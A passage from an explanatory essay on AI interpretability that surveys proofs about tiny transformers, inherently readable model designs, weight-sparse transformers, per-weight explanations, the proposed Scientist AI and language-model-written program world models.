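| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
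| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Uses the full explanation with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, which makes them a strict test of the explanation. When a transformer's attention followed the single pattern more closely, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the same test on networks trained on another mathematical task. Its explanation led to guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks, and the paper argues that earlier explanations had not fully accounted for the networks' behaviour.

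The main obstacle to larger models is that small unexplained errors add up. If a million errors each have a size of 1 and random signs, their sum will usually be around 1,000. A proof that can't show the signs are random has to allow for a sum of 1,000,000. Even in the tiny transformers, when Gross and colleagues simplified several grids of weights separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

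People also have to write the proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies dictionaries whose features are shared across layers, calls this the key bottleneck for larger models.

These proofs are not enough to rule out a dangerous property. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for, and any one of them might trigger the dangerous behavior. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property, which is easy to write for "returns the largest number", but nobody has one for "deceives the user". Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about how errors typically combine. Such arguments might extend to larger models, but they would give less protection against a rare input on which the errors combine unusually.

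## Can a model be built to be understood without losing ability?

The proofs about tiny transformers gave stronger guarantees when a transformer's attention closely followed one simple pattern. Designers could therefore try to build models that are simple inside from the start, instead of looking for simplicity after training. But such models might be less capable than ones trained without restrictions.

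In the discussion under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the pseudonymous writer gwern offered the slogan that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, with the corollary that a model which appears both useful and interpretable isn't really interpretable. The corollary makes the slogan hard to refute, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a model that people only think they understand. That dismissal is sometimes right, as with the "utility" variable in the drinks model, but it is much less convincing for simulators such as RenderMan, whose programmers can change a part and get the result they expected.

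Byrnes's narrower claim, about human-level general intelligence only, is more plausible, but only a readable model with that ability could refute it. Smaller experiments can still measure how much accuracy a model loses, or how much more computation it needs, when it is designed to be easier to read. A commenter in the same discussion who works on probabilistic programming expects this tradeoff to depend on the subject. For example, readable programs may do worse at low-level visual patterns but not at describing how furniture is built from parts.

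### Making a transformer infer the task

Some people hope that a model can be built to be understood without losing any ability, because a model that infers the real cause of its data should also cope better with unfamiliar cases. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*

Suppose a model is given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and has to predict the output for 10. It could infer the rule "multiply by 3" and predict 30. Or it could copy the output of the most similar earlier input, which gives 6. This shortcut works fairly well as long as new inputs are close to old ones.

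An ordinary transformer can take the shortcut because it can compare the new input directly with every example. Mittal and colleagues built a version that can't make this comparison. One network compresses the examples into a short list of numbers, and a second network receives only this list and the new input. They called this version the explicit model and the ordinary transformer the implicit model, and gave both about the same number of parameters.

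They trained both kinds from scratch on many tasks, each with its own hidden task variable. In linear regression, the variable was the multiplier. In pattern puzzles from IQ tests, it was the rule behind the pattern. Another task used real measurements from cells in which biologists had targeted one or two genes, and those genes were the variable.

On new cases like those in training, all the models did well, and the implicit model was usually slightly ahead. Mittal and colleagues then tested the models on less familiar cases. For regression and classification, they drew inputs from a distribution three times as wide. For the puzzles and the gene data, they used new combinations of familiar parts. The explicit model still had no significant advantage. All the models did much worse on the wider regression inputs, though the implicit model's performance fell slightly less. On the other tasks,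 all the models did fairly well, with similar results.

The explicit model might have failed to infer the task variable, or it might have inferred it and used it badly. To find out which, the researchers trained the model so that its list of numbers also predicted the true variable. This hardly helped, apart from a small gain on the puzzles. Then they replaced the second network with the correct formula, which in linear regression multiplies the inferred number by the input. Performance on unfamiliar cases improved greatly, and the models solved most of the tasks. The exception was a regression task whose hidden variable was all the weights of a small neural network, which are probably too many to infer from the examples.

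In the example above, the explicit model would typically have found the 3 but not learned to multiply it by 10. Even with the right variable, ordinary training didn't produce a rule for using it that held outside the training range.

The explicit model was easier to read, though. In most tasks, a weighted sum of the numbers in the list was enough to recover the true variable. The researchers could also change the explicit model's predictions by editing the list. In a game where potions transform stones according to hidden rules, they replaced the part of the list that seemed to represent one rule with the corresponding part from a game with a different rule, and the predictions changed as the new rule required. They couldn't do the same with the implicit model.

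This is small-scale evidence against gwern's slogan, since the explicit model became much easier to inspect and lost only a little accuracy. But in larger tests of linear regression, with up to 250 input numbers, the implicit model reliably did better unless the explicit one had the correct formula. The tasks also suited the design, because a short list can hold a multiplier or the rule of a puzzle, but nobody knows what list would summarise a page of ordinary text.

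### Layers of named concepts

A language model with a concept layer has a similar bottleneck, but its designers choose the concepts the layer represents. They might train one unit to detect legal advice and another to detect sarcasm. If everything after the layer depends only on these units, a reader can see which concepts led to an answer and change their values.

The network that detects the concepts is still as opaque as any other. A unit named "sarcasm" might respond to exclamation marks, so its name needs the same checks as a feature's label. Designers also have to decide whether to keep information that fits none of their concepts. Discarding it makes the model less capable, but if they keep it in extra unnamed units, an answer may depend mostly on those units, much as an attribution graph may depend mostly on its error nodes.

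Mittal and colleagues tried something close to this when they trained the list to predict the true task variable. Their result suggests that using named concepts doesn't have to make a small model much worse, but won't improve it. They knew the one variable that mattered in their tasks, which is a much easier starting point than having to choose concepts for a language model.

### Why learned models end up dense

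Designers who don't want to choose the variables could instead require the graph to be sparse, with each variable affecting only a few others. There is good reason to expect this to work, because most of what happens in a video follows from a few objects and how they move. An accurate model might therefore need few arrows between variables.

Sparse graphs are hard to find. Just ten variables in a fixed order have 45 possible arrows between them, which gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible graphs. A practical learning algorithm replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number. It starts with every possible connection, then strengthens or weakens each one a little at a time. To learn how each variable depends on its parents, it uses a flexible formula with adjustable numbers. Computing the posterior over all these numbers would take too much computation, so the algorithm keeps a single good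 setting. This makes the search for a sparse graph very similar to training an ordinary neural network.

On this argument, networks are dense because dense models are easier to search for, even if the world itself is sparse. Better algorithms or different computer chips could change that. But an accurate model can only be so sparse. A few objects may explain most of a video, but the rest depends on details such as texture and lighting, and each needs more connections.

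### Priors that reward readability

A learner can also prefer readable models explicitly, through a prior over models. It then looks for the model with the highest value of

log P(data | model) + log P(model)

where P(model) is larger for models that people find easier to understand. One could measure this by timing people as they predict what each model will do. Suppose model A fits the data better than model B, with log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,003. The data then favour A by about 20 to 1. If people predict B's outputs much faster, and the prior favours B by 64 to 1 for that reason, B wins by about 3 to 1.

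This prior favors what designers want, but every comparison needs a user study, and nobody can step through a model with a million parts. For large models, designers need a stand-in that a computer can calculate, such as the number of nonzero weights. A limit on this number is also a prior, since it gives zero probability to every network that exceeds it. But a network can have few connections and still be hard to understand, so researchers have to test whether reducing the number makes networks easier to understand.

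### Transformers made mostly of zeros

The most thorough test so far comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code.

1. They start with a network in which any weight can differ from zero.
2. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.
3. They keep fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives.

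Starting with a dense network makes the search easier, as expected from the argument about sparse graphs. The finished network has so few connections that spreading one concept over many neurons would use up a large share of them.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do each task when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse transformers were about 16 times smaller than those in dense transformers that predicted code equally well overall.

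One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. When the researchers removed only circuits like this one, the networks did badly on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

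Understanding a second circuit made it possible to predict some of the network's mistakes. The circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the network writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.07. A list inside another list has two open brackets. If the text is 20 tokens long, the average is 0.10 and the network correctly writes two closing brackets. If the text is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.05 and the network writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full network. They also made the network wrongly write two brackets by putting unmatched ones in a comment. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense transformers of similar ability, which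 suggests that they use a similar method.

### What the zeros cost

Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for its other circuits. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

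Their experiments also show how readability trades against ability. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the network without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Training on more text improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger. The researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

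Small circuits weren't always easy to understand. Gao and colleagues chose three because they looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Holding the other nodes at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. In early trials, the circuits did much worse when the other nodes took values from unrelated text.

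One way around this trade-off is to use a sparse network to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with translators between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, which became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense network with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

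### Describing one weight at a time

The 20 tasks cover very little of what even a small network does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether single weights can be understood across all of a network's training data. They set one weight to zero, found where in the text the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters.

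To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the network's error by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a rule needs 0.75 to pass. The rule also mustn't apply to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

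| Network | Rules that pass on the text they came from | Rules that reliably pass on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia 70M) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero, which need no explanation. Sparsity clearly helps, and the gap between sparse and dense networks widens on new text because most of the rules for dense networks reflect chance patterns in the original sample. About a quarter of the weights that matter most in the sparse networks had a reliable rule, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse network had none. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

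### Scientist AI

Sparse transformers contain no explicit priors or named causes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would have both. It is meant to explain and predict the world without goals of its own.

Its world model would propose theories, each made of statements in ordinary or formal language and the causal links between them. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. If two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it 10%, the answer is 50%. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down.

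The latent variables are statements that may be true or false, such as "the witness lied". To learn about them from ordinary text, the system has to separate what people wrote from what is true. For example, "someone wrote that the drug works" is observed, while "the drug works" is a latent variable that might explain it. Other latent variables, such as the writer's motives, might also explain it. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a step called truthification, which would rewrite the text used to train today's models as statements that make this distinction.

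This design partly answers Wentworth's objection that a variable's name doesn't affect a model's answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes a network that takes a statement in ordinary language as its input. Replacing "rain" with a random string would change the network's answer, whereas the sprinkler tables would give the same answer as before. But people would still have to check that the network's probabilities for "it is raining" track whether it is actually raining.

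The theories are meant to be readable, but neural networks would propose them and calculate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that the calculation will generally remain uninterpretable, and compare it to the intuition of a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but can't say how she guesses where a splash will land. Their other example is the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page, though a program needs a large network to play it well. Someone who has read the rules understands the game without knowing why the program chose a move.

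A user could ask for an explanation of any answer, then for an explanation of each step. The explanation is faithful only if the opaque network's outputs are consistent with it. One way to check this is with the law of total probability. In the sprinkler network, the probability of wet grass is 0.916 if it rained and 0.378 if it didn't, and the probability of rain is 0.5. The overall probability of wet grass must therefore be 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.647. If a network gave these three probabilities but gave 0.8 when queried directly about wet grass, rain would not be the explanation of its answer.

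*Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that Scientist AI's training would penalise such disagreements, so that a well-trained system gives the same answer by either route. It tests whether today's leading language models, which lack this training, already do so when they must infer the latent variable from evidence. This consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, since a network can be consistent and wrong.

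Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI can be much more interpretable than a single large network and predict at least as well. They support this with arguments, and acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories about narrow subjects. In July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical framework for the system in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The framework concerns whether the system could develop goals, so it doesn't settle whether people could understand the system or how well it would predict. Mittal and colleagues found that separating the inferred variable from the prediction helped only when people supplied the right formula. Scientist AI would have to find such formulas itself, which is a reason for caution.

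### Programs written by language models

Language models can already write theories as computer code. *One Life to Learn* (2025) uses one to model games that involve chance and whose rules it isn't given. A program compares the state of the game before and after each action, and the language model proposes laws that might explain each change. Each law covers a single game mechanic and is written both as an English sentence and as Python code that specifies when the law applies and what it does. A later stage estimates the laws' parameters.

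Here an opaque language model proposes the laws before anyone uses the finished model. After that, a computer can run the laws without the language model, and a programmer can read, test or replace any one of them. This is an advantage over Scientist AI, whose networks would take part in every answer. But we still can't see why the language model proposed these laws and not others, and any law it failed to propose will be missing.

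The English sentence is still only a label, so if it gives a plant's ripening time as ten steps but the code sets it to twelve, the model will use twelve. But a programmer can find this mistake by reading a few lines, which is far easier than checking a neuron. It is harder to tell whether the method extends beyond games, which suit it because their designers wrote them as collections of separate rules. The program that models handwritten characters had the same advantage.

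### Why a readable learner may become opaque

More data can push a learner to stop writing readable theories. If it writes its theories in a general programming language, one of the theories it can write is a neural network.

Suppose a readable theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, while a rival theory contains a network with a million 8-bit weights and so takes about 8 million bits. A prior that favours short theories makes the readable one far more probable at first. But if the network's better predictions save a tenth of a bit per observation, they make up the difference after about 80 million observations, and the posterior then favours the theory with the network. Such a prior therefore protects readability only while data are scarce, or where no network predicts better.

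Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a theory could include the parameters of a learned predictor, but they expect this to be a last resort, because the system would favor any shorter theory that explained the data equally well. They are right if a shorter theory exists and the system can find it. One probably exists for the motion of planets, but nobody has found one for telling cats from dogs in photographs. Designers could forbid networks inside theories, but the system's predictions would then be worse.

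The need for speed also pushes engineers toward less readable systems. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests that engineers could make a slow, readable system faster by training a network to imitate its reasoning, but warns that this would bring back some of the old problems. Scientist AI relies on such a network from the start, because exact inference would take too long.

An opaque part does less harm if it has a narrow job that people can test, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. But if the learner keeps improving by relying more on such parts, the readable theory will explain less of how the learner reaches its answers.
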